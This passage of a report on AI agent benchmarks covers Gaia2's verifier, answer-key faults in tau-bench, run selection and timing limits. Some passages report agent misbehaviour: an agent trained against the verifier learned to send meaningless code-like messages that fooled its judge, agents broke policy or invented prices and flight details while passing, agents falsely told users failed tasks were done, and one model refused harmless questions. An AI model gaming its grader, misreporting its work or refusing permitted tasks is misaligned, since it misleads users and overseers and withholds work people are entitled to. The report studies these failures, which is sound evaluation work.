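A grading program can credit an agent with a task it got wrong (a *false pass*) or reject a run that was right (a *false failure*). Gaia2's verifier, which compares an agent's write actions with the ones annotators recorded, could make either mistake.

### How Meta tested the verifier

Froger and colleagues first tested the verifier on artificial cases. They altered the oracle actions in ways they knew would either keep a run correct or make it incorrect, then checked that the verifier gave the right verdict. These tests were quick but could only catch mistakes the team had thought of, so the team also collected 450 runs by agents built on various models and labelled each by hand with the correct verdict.

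For comparison, the researchers had a language model do all the grading alone. It received all the agent's actions and all the criteria, including those for order and timing, and decided whether the run passed. They also tried the verifier with different models judging free text.

| Grader | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier with Llama 3.3 70B (standard) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
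| Verifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Verifier with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

*Precision* is the share of passed runs that were real successes, so false passes lower it. *Recall* is the share of real successes that passed, so false failures lower it. The figures imply that about 140 of the 450 runs were real successes. The standard verifier failed about seven of these and passed one or two unsuccessful runs. Llama on its own failed about 24 real successes and passed about 100 unsuccessful runs, so nearly half of its passes were false.

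Changing the judge also affects the grading, though less. With Gemini or Claude as the judge, the verifier failed about 15 good runs, compared with seven with Llama. Froger and colleagues had adjusted the judge's instructions using Llama, which may explain why the other models did worse. At these error rates, an agent that really solved 40% of scenarios would score about 38% with Llama, the standard judge, and 36% with either of the others. Two Gaia2 scores that differ by a couple of points are therefore hard to compare unless the same judge graded both.

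Very low scores are less reliable than high ones. If an agent really solved only 1% of scenarios, about a third of its passes would be false, because it would have few real successes and any of its many failures could be graded as a pass by mistake. That estimate is rough, since it is based on one or two false passes.

### Mistakes outside the test

The 450 labels test whether the verifier applies Gaia2's rules correctly, not whether the rules are fair. For example, when the verifier rejects a message sent through Messages instead of Chats, the verdict counts as correct because a labeller following the same rules would reject it too. Recall could be lower than 0.95 if it were measured against what users would accept.

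The labelled runs are also weak evidence of how well the verifier grades agents that have learned to fool it. Developers can use its verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. When Froger and colleagues did this with an early version of the verifier, the agent learned to send long, code-like messages that the judge accepted even though they contained no meaningful information. This happened in Search scenarios, where the only write action is the answer to the user, so the agent could pass just by fooling the judge.

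The team added a check on the style of the agent's text, which stopped the exploit in later experiments. This is good evidence that the check works against this exploit, but weaker evidence that further training wouldn't uncover another one.

### Faults in other benchmarks

Agents can pass by mistake even without such training. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular benchmarks, including GAIA, tau-bench and WebArena. In seven, the grading didn't reliably show whether the agent had done the task. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the skill being tested, or fail despite having it. All ten had gaps in how they reported results.

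In tau-bench, an agent built on GPT-4o passes 35% of the airline tasks, while an agent that sends only empty replies passes 38%. The tasks passed by the empty replies ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the right outcome is an unchanged database, and an agent that does nothing leaves it unchanged. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this weakness.

A competent agent should refuse these requests too, so the 38 points they add to an airline score can be deserved. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of tau-bench, measured the effect by counting empty and malformed replies as failures. The scores of strong models changed little, while those of small models such as Qwen3.5-4B fell substantially, so the loophole mainly inflates the scores of weak agents.

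Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong agents more than those of weak ones. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every tau-bench task and estimated that mistakes in the keys capped scores at about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. In one task, a customer's flight has been delayed. The airline's policy allows compensation only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer doesn't want to do. The answer key still requires a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

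Cuadron and colleagues also found 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions too vague. Some customers ask to pay with "the credit card" when they have two on file, and the grading program accepts only one. Yao and colleagues had missed these ambiguities despite their many trial runs.

The Amazon team corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and tested three models on both versions. These are the airline scores, averaged over three runs:

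| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

After the corrections, GPT-5 went from last place to first. Some of the improvement may come from fuller instructions that made the tasks easier, but a buyer choosing by the original ranking would have picked a different model.

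Others have since acted on the audit. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks warns of known faults in 24 of the 50, and a separate *Benchmark* page ranks agents on the other 26. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind Yao and colleagues' benchmark, released tau3-bench with corrections, many from Amazon's audit and several from Anthropic. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* reports more than 75 task fixes in total. Sierra now marks Yao and colleagues' original code as outdated. A tau-bench score therefore means little unless the task version is also given.

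A broken task can also look like a very hard one. A May 2026 revision of Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line work, changed 28 of its 89 tasks. One had asked for a query in one database language while its test expected another. Several tasks that no model had solved became solvable, and none remained unsolved afterwards. Of the 28 tasks, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) counts 16 whose instructions and tests did not match, 12 affected by drift (changes over time in things a task relies on) and eight with faults in the environment. Some tasks had more than one of these problems.

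Such a mismatch can be repaired by changing either the instructions or the test. In its own corrected version, the company Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the tests checked. The Terminal-Bench team more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the grader expects can give away part of the answer. Gaia2's messaging problem presents the same choice. Annotators can name the app in the request, which makes the task slightly easier, or the verifier can accept either app, which makes the grading more complicated.

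Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had broken because the real websites had changed. This is less of a danger for Gaia2, whose phone is a closed simulation.

### Right result, wrong procedure

Correcting the answer keys doesn't help with corrupt success, where an agent reaches the right end state but breaks a rule on the way. To find out how common this is, *Beyond Task Completion* ran three models on tau-bench, four times per task. GPT-5 then read the policy, the reference solution and the full record of each run, and checked six things:

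- Did the agent follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy accurately?
- Did its actions match what it said it had done?
- Did it report prices, dates and other data accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

A run kept its pass only if it met all six conditions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one, depending on the model and the type of task. For the shop, the results were:

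| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@1 with all six checks | Pass^4 | Pass^4 with all six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |

Mistral beats Kimi on the ordinary score but falls behind when procedure is also graded. In many of its lapses, Mistral made up details such as prices and flight information. These don't show up in the database but could seriously mislead a customer.

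People reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% of them, so GPT-5 probably didn't report many false violations. But the reviewers checked only the violations GPT-5 had reported, so it could still have missed others, perhaps more often in its own runs.

The bigger problem with the 27–78% range is that every violation counts the same. A slightly wrong description of the refund policy cancels a pass, just as an unauthorised refund does. *Willful Disobedience* found many breaches that would hardly matter to a customer. In 128 of 140 Claude runs, for example, the agent broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Wrong answer keys may also add to the count, since an agent has to break the policy to pass the delayed-flight task.

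Even so, the invented prices are enough to show that a correct database doesn't guarantee good service. Gaia2's verifier would catch some of these lapses, since an extra write action fails the run and a judge reads the agent's messages. But the verifier ignores read actions, so it would miss an agent that opened private emails unrelated to the task.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes corrupt success from *false success*, in which an agent tells the user it has finished a task that failed. End-state grading catches false success because it checks the database rather than the agent's message. A user who relies on that message may not discover the failure until, for example, a booked cab doesn't arrive.

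### Which runs count?

Even with perfect grading, a company can raise its score by choosing which runs to report. Leni, which makes an AI business analyst, reported that its system answered 77.6% of GAIA's 165 public questions correctly. In July 2026, its team published a correction in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* after regrading all 803 stored runs with GAIA's official scoring program.

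The grading had been sound, but the selection had not. For Level 1, the company had counted the best of three attempts at each question. For Level 2, it had used single attempts, and for Level 3 it had combined results from more than one round of testing. The same stored runs support four different scores:

| Which runs count | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per question, with possible leaks counted as failures | 117 | 70.9% |
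| One attempt per question | 124 | 75.2% |
| The original mixture | 128 | 77.6% |
| The best of all attempts | 137 | 83.0% |

The lowest score counts seven correct runs as failures because GAIA's answers are on the web. In those runs, the agent came across the address of a page known to carry GAIA material, usually in a list of search results. Failing all seven is probably too harsh, since the agent may never have opened the page.

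The 2.4-point correction is small compared with the single-attempt score's statistical uncertainty range of 68% to 81%. But taking the best of several attempts can only raise a score, whereas uncertainty can move it either way. The gain can be large. The best-of-all score is almost eight points above the single-attempt score, with no change to the system.

Readers of Gaia2 scores also have to rely on the submitters. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* carries a warning that all its scores are self-reported. Submitters run the public scenarios on their own computers and upload the results with *traces*, logs of what the agent did. The 16 entries from September 2025 all come from Meta, each with three runs and a margin of error for every split.

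Submitters need the oracle actions to run the verifier, so the correct solutions to these scenarios are public. An agent can't look them up during a run, because the simulated phone has no web browser, but a developer could train a model on them. Outsiders can use the traces to regrade a submission, much as Leni's team did with its own runs, but they can't tell from the traces whether a submitter made ten runs and uploaded the best three.

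## How well do agents score, and how do people compare?

When Hugging Face announced Gaia2 on September 22, 2025, the best agent scored 42.1%. It ran on GPT-5 at high *reasoning effort*, a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. Froger and colleagues tested every model in the same ReAct scaffold. These are some of their pass@1 scores, in percent:

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
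|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
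| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 15.7 |

GPT-5 (high) came first on four of the seven splits. On Adaptability, its score and Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking's are too close to separate statistically. It scored zero on Time because its reasoning took so long that it acted too late. Five other entries in the table beat it on Agent2Agent, where an agent has to work through other agents.

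The overall score weights all seven splits equally, so a user with particular needs might rank the models differently. Someone who mostly wants an agent to revise plans, meet deadlines and work with other agents would look at Adaptability, Time and Agent2Agent. On those three splits, Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking averages 27.7% and GPT-5 (high) averages 19.4%.

Grok-4 has the most uneven results. It matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search but solved only 8.8% of Execution scenarios, which require many changes to the phone.

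### What the stronger agents did differently

Agents that called the model more often per scenario tended to score higher. Froger and colleagues take this as evidence that exploration helps, since an agent that explores before changing anything knows more when it acts. That is plausible, but weak agents also make fewer calls because Gaia2 ends a run at the first failed turn, which probably explains part of the correlation.

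Scores also rose with the amount of text an agent produced, though Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi-K2 scored well for how little they wrote. The "Thinking" versions of Claude and Qwen wrote more at each step than the standard versions, but they needed fewer steps and cost less per solved scenario. All the models used the apps in similar proportions, so the gaps in their scores probably reflect general ability more than trouble with a particular app.

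GPT-5 (low) and Claude 4 Sonnet scored almost the same overall, but Claude cost about three times as much and worked much faster. The better choice depends on whether the user is short of money or time. Grok-4 was expensive for its score, while Kimi-K2 was cheap. These comparisons use September 2025 prices, which are out of date. Froger and colleagues argue that benchmarks should report successes per dollar alongside accuracy.

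Froger and colleagues also counted how many scenarios each agent solved for less than a given cost. Every agent's count levels off as the limit rises, and they suggest that the models or their scaffolds lack something that more spending can't supply. But the count has to level off, because it can't exceed the total number of scenarios the agent solved. The leveling off shows that few successes were expensive, but it is little evidence of whether a failed run would have succeeded with a bigger budget.

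GPT-5's results at three effort settings are better evidence on that point. Its overall score rose from 18.2% at minimal effort to 34.6% at low and 42.1% at high, so the second increase in effort raised the score less than half as much as the first. From low to high effort, its Agent2Agent score fell by almost seven points.

Agent2Agent reuses scenarios from the first five splits, so a model's average on those five is a rough baseline for how it does alone. GPT-5 (high) scored 48% alone and 18% with other agents, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 38% to 28%. Llama 4 Maverick, a much weaker model, stayed about the same, at 7% and 9%. In further tests, Llama made fewer faulty tool calls when it handed more of the apps to other agents, but Claude had no more successes per token. Froger and colleagues suggest that delegation helps only when its benefits outweigh the overhead of passing messages.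 They also tested teams with one model as the manager and the other as the workers. The all-Llama team scored 8.5% and the all-Claude team 29.3%. The two mixed teams scored 16.2% and 18.3%, though the paper's table and text differ on which was which. Either way, replacing Llama with Claude in either role raised the score, but a Claude manager with Llama workers still scored well below the all-Claude team.

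### What is known about newer models

The latest recorded scores on all seven splits date from September 2025. In June 2026, Meta's leaderboard still listed only the company's own 16 entries from that month. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 Terminus, scored 23.1%, ahead of Kimi-K2, which Froger and colleagues had called the best open model (one that anyone can download and run).

Later results cover only parts of the benchmark. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, translated four of the splits into ten languages and tested seven newer models. These are some of their scores on the English originals, in percent:

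| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.1 | 95.6 | 71.6 | 75.6 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 41.4 | 58.8 | 68.4 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 73.8 | 94.3 | 42.8 | 55.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5 | 85.6 | 36.9 | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.2 | 86.9 | 44.4 | 51.2 | 62.2 |

These figures can't be compared directly with the 42.1% from 2025, because a scenario counts as solved here if any of three runs passes, whereas Froger and colleagues averaged the three runs. Caciolai and colleagues say they chose their measure for comparability with Gaia2, but Gaia2's published scores don't use it. The two measures give very different results. Across the ten other languages, Gemma 4 31B solved 51% of scenarios in at least one of three runs. In a separate test with slightly different settings, it passed only 31% of single runs.

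The four splits also leave out Time, Noise and Agent2Agent, where scores were low in 2025. On these four, GPT-5 (high) averaged 60.3% with single attempts, so GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are not clearly better than GPT-5, even though they had three tries. The best sign of progress is Claude Opus 4.7's 75.6% on Adaptability, where the highest score in 2025 was 42.1%. Extra attempts probably don't explain the whole increase.

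GPT-5.4 did worse on Ambiguity with three tries than GPT-5 (high) did with one. This may have more to do with the set-up than the model, because Caciolai and colleagues used another scaffold, OpenClaw, and left the commercial models on their default reasoning effort. Kimi-2.6 scored near zero in OpenClaw because the scaffold dropped parts of its output, so they ran it in a different scaffold.

Strict grading may also have lowered scores in both years. Caciolai and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with human labels on 414 Gaia2 runs. With the same judge model that Froger and colleagues used, the verifier agreed with the human majority on 88% of runs, compared with the 98% agreement that Froger and colleagues reported. The verifier's pass rate was also 11 percentage points lower than that of the human labels, which suggests that agents sometimes fail for work a person would accept.

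In the other ten languages, average scores were between 8.8 and 18.4 points lower than in English. Part of this gap comes from translation errors. One search task asks about events whose titles begin with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" with words that mean job titles. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the English version in all three attempts but never solved these translations. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that the agent's own mistakes account for 55% of Claude's gap, translation errors for 35% and the verifier for 10%. English scores therefore overstate how well the agent serves people who use other languages, but by less than the full gap.

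*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* provides the closest comparison with the 2025 results. It ran newer models in a plain ReAct loop on 128 Gaia2 scenarios from the Execution, Search, Adaptability and Time splits. Gemini 3 Flash scored 46.9%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 44.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2 33.6%. GPT-5 (high) averaged 47.3% on the same four splits in 2025.

Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter and faster model, did about as well overall as the best agent of 2025. It scored 25 points higher on Time but lower on Execution and Adaptability. With only 128 scenarios, each of these averages could be off by eight or nine points in either direction. The best system in the study, which combined several agents, scored 55.5%.

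Readers will need to interpret future scores more carefully, because researchers have started to train models on the public scenarios. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) used 458 of the 800 scenarios for training and kept 189 for the final test, all from simulated phones that were not used in training. Without this separation, a developer could report a high score that mostly reflected familiarity with the tasks.

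None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Are the tasks easy for people?

According to Froger and colleagues, an average annotator can solve every Gaia2 scenario but takes longer than all the models. The annotators were slower partly because they worked through ARE's web page instead of a real phone's software.

That is a weaker claim than a human score of 100%. Annotators had already removed the scenarios they disagreed on, so people could solve the rest almost by definition. This doesn't show how often a person would satisfy the verifier on the first try. Someone who sent one extra friendly message, or ordered the cab 40 seconds late, would fail just as an agent does.

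Two other benchmarks gave people and models the same tasks. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used web tasks and games that keep running while the player thinks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used short questions that take most people a minute or two. The table shows success on a single attempt.

| Test | People | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
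| Realtime-Bench, web tasks | 7.3% | 52.2% |
| Realtime-Bench, games | 72.0% | 31.7% |
| Humanity's First Exam | 90.8% | 97.8% |

Realtime-Bench has 30 web tasks and 20 games. One web task is to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and one game is to steer a moving snake to eat five apples. Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people online, and five different people attempted each web task and game. Calculated from the percentages, they succeeded in 11 of 150 attempts at the web tasks and 72 of 100 attempts at the games.

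GPT-6 Astra, the best agent on the web tasks, succeeded about seven times as often as people. Tang and colleagues think agents have an advantage there because they can quickly absorb detailed instructions and already know a lot about such sites, while people may need more time to learn unfamiliar rules. Speed matters more in the games, where people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds.

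The set-up made the web tasks easier for agents in two ways. With each screenshot, they received a list of the items they could click and what each one did. The time it took to carry out a click or type text also did not count towards the time limit, whereas people had to move a real mouse while the auction went on. Each human attempt also came from a different person, who may never have seen a site like it. Someone who bids in auctions every week would surely do better than 7%.

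In the games, the set-up favoured people. They watched the screen continuously, while agents saw one screenshot per second, so an obstacle could change direction between screenshots. More frequent screenshots might narrow the gap, but only if the agent could process and act on them quickly enough.

Tang and colleagues adjusted the tasks so that people could feasibly do them, but evidently nearly everyone can still fail such a task when they get only one timed attempt.

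### Easy questions, answered every time

Humanity's First Exam consists of questions about text and pictures, with no tools, time limit or errands. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that would make people laugh when a leading model got them wrong, and they kept only those that at least one model in a panel had failed. Most of the models in the final test were newer than those in the panel.

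Four people answered each original question without a calculator, a search engine or AI. They were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 candidate questions. The team then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that were ambiguous or otherwise faulty. People were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 that remained. This selection raises the human score, much as it did for GAIA, but the five most consistent models still scored higher, at 96% to 98%.

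The benchmark's main measure is much stricter. Each of the 136 questions has three close variants, with changes such as different names or a different picture layout. Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. The top five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Small differences in accuracy can become large under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but 29.4 points behind on runs of 16, partly because it refused to answer some of these harmless questions.

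GPT-6.2 Astra is right on 97.8% of attempts, and it answered 92.4% of questions correctly 16 times in a row. If its mistakes were independent, the second figure would be only 70% (0.978¹⁶). It is higher because the mistakes are concentrated in a few questions that the model gets wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating an attempt can help only with questions that a model sometimes gets right.

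People weren't tested for consistency in this way, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. The four people all answered correctly on only 86 of the 136 original questions (63%). One person answering the same question four times would probably be more consistent than four different people, but it would be a mistake to assume that people would score close to 100% on the stricter measure.

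People and models also tend to fail on different questions. People did worst on mathematical and logical questions and best on pictures, while models did the reverse. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. People's errors included naming a real treaty when the question was about an event that had never happened. So a question's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model, and an average score can hide weaknesses that a human colleague would not have.

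Gaia2's agents call tools instead of looking at a screen, and one mistaken write action fails the whole scenario, so consistency matters more than visual perception. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, completes a 20-step task only 67% of the time.

People no longer outperform the best systems on short questions with a single answer. These systems have matched people on GAIA and scored higher than individuals on Humanity's First Exam. People still do better at fast games, at least compared with agents that see one frame per second. On the timed web tasks, agents did better than people, though practised users might change that.

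For phone errands, the claim was clearly right in 2025, if "easy" means that a person can do the task with enough time. Whether it still holds depends on the errand. Claude Opus 4.7 solved nearly all the Search scenarios within three tries, but it still failed more than a quarter of the Ambiguity scenarios, where the agent only has to notice that a request doesn't make sense and tell the user.

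## What happens when thinking uses up time?

GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score on Gaia2 in 2025, but it solved none of the Time scenarios. When researchers stopped counting the time it spent thinking, it solved a third of them. How much slowness hurts an agent's performance depends on the kind of time limit it faces.

### Three kinds of time limit

Some actions are due at a set moment, such as the follow-up message to Jo in Gaia2. Slow thinking does little harm here if the agent starts early enough, because it can prepare the message and then wait. It does more harm when the action repeats. Another request is to send John Doe "Hi" every 30 seconds for five minutes, and an agent that takes a minute over each step can't keep up.

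Other time limits arise because an opportunity closes, as when an auction ends or newly stocked shoes sell out. The agent often doesn't know when the opportunity will open, so it can't do all its thinking beforehand. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the game Snake. The agent chose to turn left, which was safe when it saw the screen, but it took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. The snake moved down before the turn took effect, and it hit a deadly obstacle.

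A time budget for the whole run sets no deadline for individual actions, but a long thought at one step leaves less time for the others. *TML-Bench* (2026), for example, gives data-science agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds, and marks an overrun as a timeout even if the agent has already produced a file to submit.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave 17 models 90 minutes for each of 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a broken data pipeline. A program checks the parts of each task at the end and gives partial credit. A task counts as solved if the agent earns at least 95% of the marks. The best model, Grok 4.5, solved 28.3% of the tasks, and the average was 6.4%.

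Of the 660 unsolved runs that Li and colleagues classified by how they ended, 518 (79%) ran out of time while the agent was still working. (Their totals imply 732 unsolved runs, so the breakdown leaves out 72.) A few more minutes probably wouldn't have been enough to solve many of them, since each model's timed-out runs averaged only 10% to 35% of the marks. Grok 4.20 used the least time per task, at 69.5 minutes, but didn't solve any tasks.

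Agents also stopped too soon, ending 124 runs before the budget ran out without having solved the task. Fourteen of these runs had earned at least 75% of the marks. On one task, seven models stopped with 80% to 87% of the marks and about 20 minutes left, which they could have used to check their work. Managing a budget therefore takes some sense of how much work remains, as well as speed. *AgentTime* (2026) removes the time limits from 18 benchmarks to test a related skill, whether agents can estimate and control how long they run.

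### GPT-5 and Gaia2's Time split

Gaia2's Time scenarios contain both actions due at a set moment and opportunities that close. More reasoning made GPT-5 better at ordinary errands and worse at these:

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o is a much weaker model than GPT-5 and solved only 8.3% of the Execution scenarios. It scored 5.8% on Time, about the same as GPT-5 at its fastest setting.

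Froger and colleagues also ran the split in an "instant" mode, in which generating an answer takes no simulated time. GPT-5 (high)'s score rose from zero to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%. The other models also scored higher, though the weaker ones only slightly.

Comparing the two modes separates lateness from other mistakes. In about a third of the scenarios, GPT-5 could produce the right actions but took too long. It did better than Claude when thinking took no time but worse when thinking used up time, so Claude would have been the better choice for timed errands in 2025.

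In instant mode, GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the Time scenarios, and more speed could not fix those failures. Trouble finding information or making changes can't explain most of them, since GPT-5 (high) solved most Search and Execution scenarios with the clock running. A Time scenario also requires the agent to work out when to wait, recognise the event it's waiting for among decoys, and repeat a routine without missing a round.

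Calling tools in parallel doesn't seem to fix the remaining failures. Some scenarios need several actions within a few seconds, but Gaia2's ReAct loop makes one tool call at a time, which may account for some of these failures. Froger and colleagues tested a scaffold that can make several calls at once, with thinking time counted as usual. It cut GPT-5 (low)'s average time on these scenarios by 207 seconds, but the model's score went from 2.3% to 1.0%, while Claude 4 Sonnet's went from 8.1% to 9.5%. Both score changes are small enough to be chance.

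All these models date from 2025. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Gemini 3 Flash solved about a quarter of the Time scenarios it tried, so GPT-5's score of zero is no longer a good guide to what agents can do.

### Three clocks for the same tasks

Gaia2's two modes can't show whether an agent was late because it wrote too much or because its servers were slow. Tang and colleagues tried to separate these causes in Realtime-Bench by running the same web tasks and games on three clocks.

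On the *wall clock*, the world moves on by however long the model really takes to answer, including delays at the provider's servers. On the *paused clock*, answering takes no time. The world isn't frozen for good, though, since it moves forward by one second after each action. The *token clock* charges for the length of the answer:

delay = n / (B × f)

Here *n* is the number of tokens the model generates before it acts, including its hidden reasoning. *B* is the number of tokens that fit between two screenshots, and *f* is the number of screenshots per simulated second. Tang and colleagues set *B* to 64 and *f* to 1, so one simulated second passes for every 64 tokens the model generates.

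In one game of Gomoku, which players win by getting five stones in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash used 1,501 tokens on its first move because it kept rechecking the coordinates. The game ran on the wall clock, and the move took 12.5 seconds, over the limit of ten seconds per move. On the token clock, where ten seconds is enough for 640 tokens, the move would have taken 1,501 / (64 × 1), or 23.5 seconds.

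An agent also misses information when it thinks for a long time. It doesn't receive the screenshots scheduled while it's generating an answer, and afterwards it gets only the latest one. If a price drops and rises again during those seconds, the agent may miss the change.

All 12 models ran on the wall clock, three times per task. GPT-6 Astra had the best single run, solving 44% of the tasks, and the best pass^3, at 36%. The next best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 27.3%.

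Six of the models, not including Astra, also ran on the other two clocks. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 solved 70% of the tasks on the paused clock, where thinking used no time. It solved 30% on the token clock, which advanced according to the length of its answers, and 14% on the wall clock, which measured the actual delay. The 14% is from the first of three wall-clock runs, and the average of the three was 12.7%.

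Tang and colleagues also varied the exchange rate between tokens and time. These are the scores at low reasoning effort, in percent, with the wall-clock scores averaged over three runs:

| Model | Wall clock | 32 tokens per second | 64 tokens per second | 128 tokens per second | Paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.3 | 56 | 54 | 58 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0 | 26 | 34 | 32 | 42 |
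| Claude Opus 5 | 15.3 | 30 | 44 | 56 | 62 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 15.3 | 8 | 22 | 18 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.3 | 22 | 24 | 58 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 13.3 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 22 |

The token and paused scores look like single runs of 50 tasks, so a difference of five or even ten points could be luck. The larger differences are still informative. Opus and Kimi completed many fewer tasks as the clock became stricter, which suggests that they write more than the tasks leave time for.

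Gemini 3.8 Flash's score barely fell at any token rate, so its answers must have been short enough to avoid much delay. But its score fell by half when time was measured by the wall clock. The likely cause is time that the token clock doesn't count, such as sending the screenshot over the network, waiting for a server and reading the input before the first token appears. Asking this model to think less would therefore probably help little.

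Even when thinking used up no time, no model solved more than 62% at low effort or 70% at high effort. Some of the remaining failures may have occurred because the models saw only one screenshot per second.

### Does more reasoning help?

When thinking used up no time, higher effort helped all six models. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42% to 58%, and Opus from 62% to 70%. On the token clock, where thinking did use up time, higher effort lowered Opus from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi from 24% to 36%.

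Tang and colleagues describe the effect on the wall clock as mixed too. Their example of a model that gained is Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which rose from 6% to 8%, but that comparison uses only the first run at each setting. Over all three runs, the model fell from 13.3% to 10.7% at high effort. Nine of the 12 models have both settings. On the three-run averages, six of them lost about three to seven points at high effort, and the other three gained less than 1.5 points. Extra reasoning was useless or harmful on the wall clock for most of these models, though Astra became more consistent, with its pass^3 rising from 30% to 36%.

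High reasoning effort raised Kimi's score by half on the token clock but cut it by half on the wall clock, where its answers took 7.2 seconds on average, longer than any other model's. The extra reasoning may well have improved Kimi's decisions, but on its real servers they arrived too late to be useful.

Using the fastest model available doesn't work well either. Jev, a *decision model* that picks from a list of possible actions instead of writing text, answered in under half a second but had a pass^3 of only 8%. This figure somewhat understates Jev's performance. Jev can't read screenshots, so it attempted only the 30 web tasks, and the published percentages make sense only if the 20 games count as failures. On the web tasks alone, it succeeded in 20% of attempts, compared with 52% for Astra.

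Pan and colleagues tested Jev in a separate benchmark with almost the same name, RealtimeBench. The benchmark has 180 tasks in six games, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, and scores progress from 0 to 100. The models read a description of the game instead of seeing it. Each command stays in force until a new one arrives, so Mario keeps running towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump.

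When the games paused for each decision, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per answer, which is far too slow for games of this speed. Among models fast enough to take part, the quality of decisions still mattered. The fastest model answered in a quarter of a second but averaged only 7.42, and the best score, 16.62, came from a model somewhat slower than Jev.

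### How agents miss the moment

To find out why agents failed on the wall clock, Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review the record of every run and assign each failure one main cause. It could do so for 2,326 failures and left out 227 where the evidence was unclear. It attributed 41.0% to three kinds of timing mistake:

| Mistake | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
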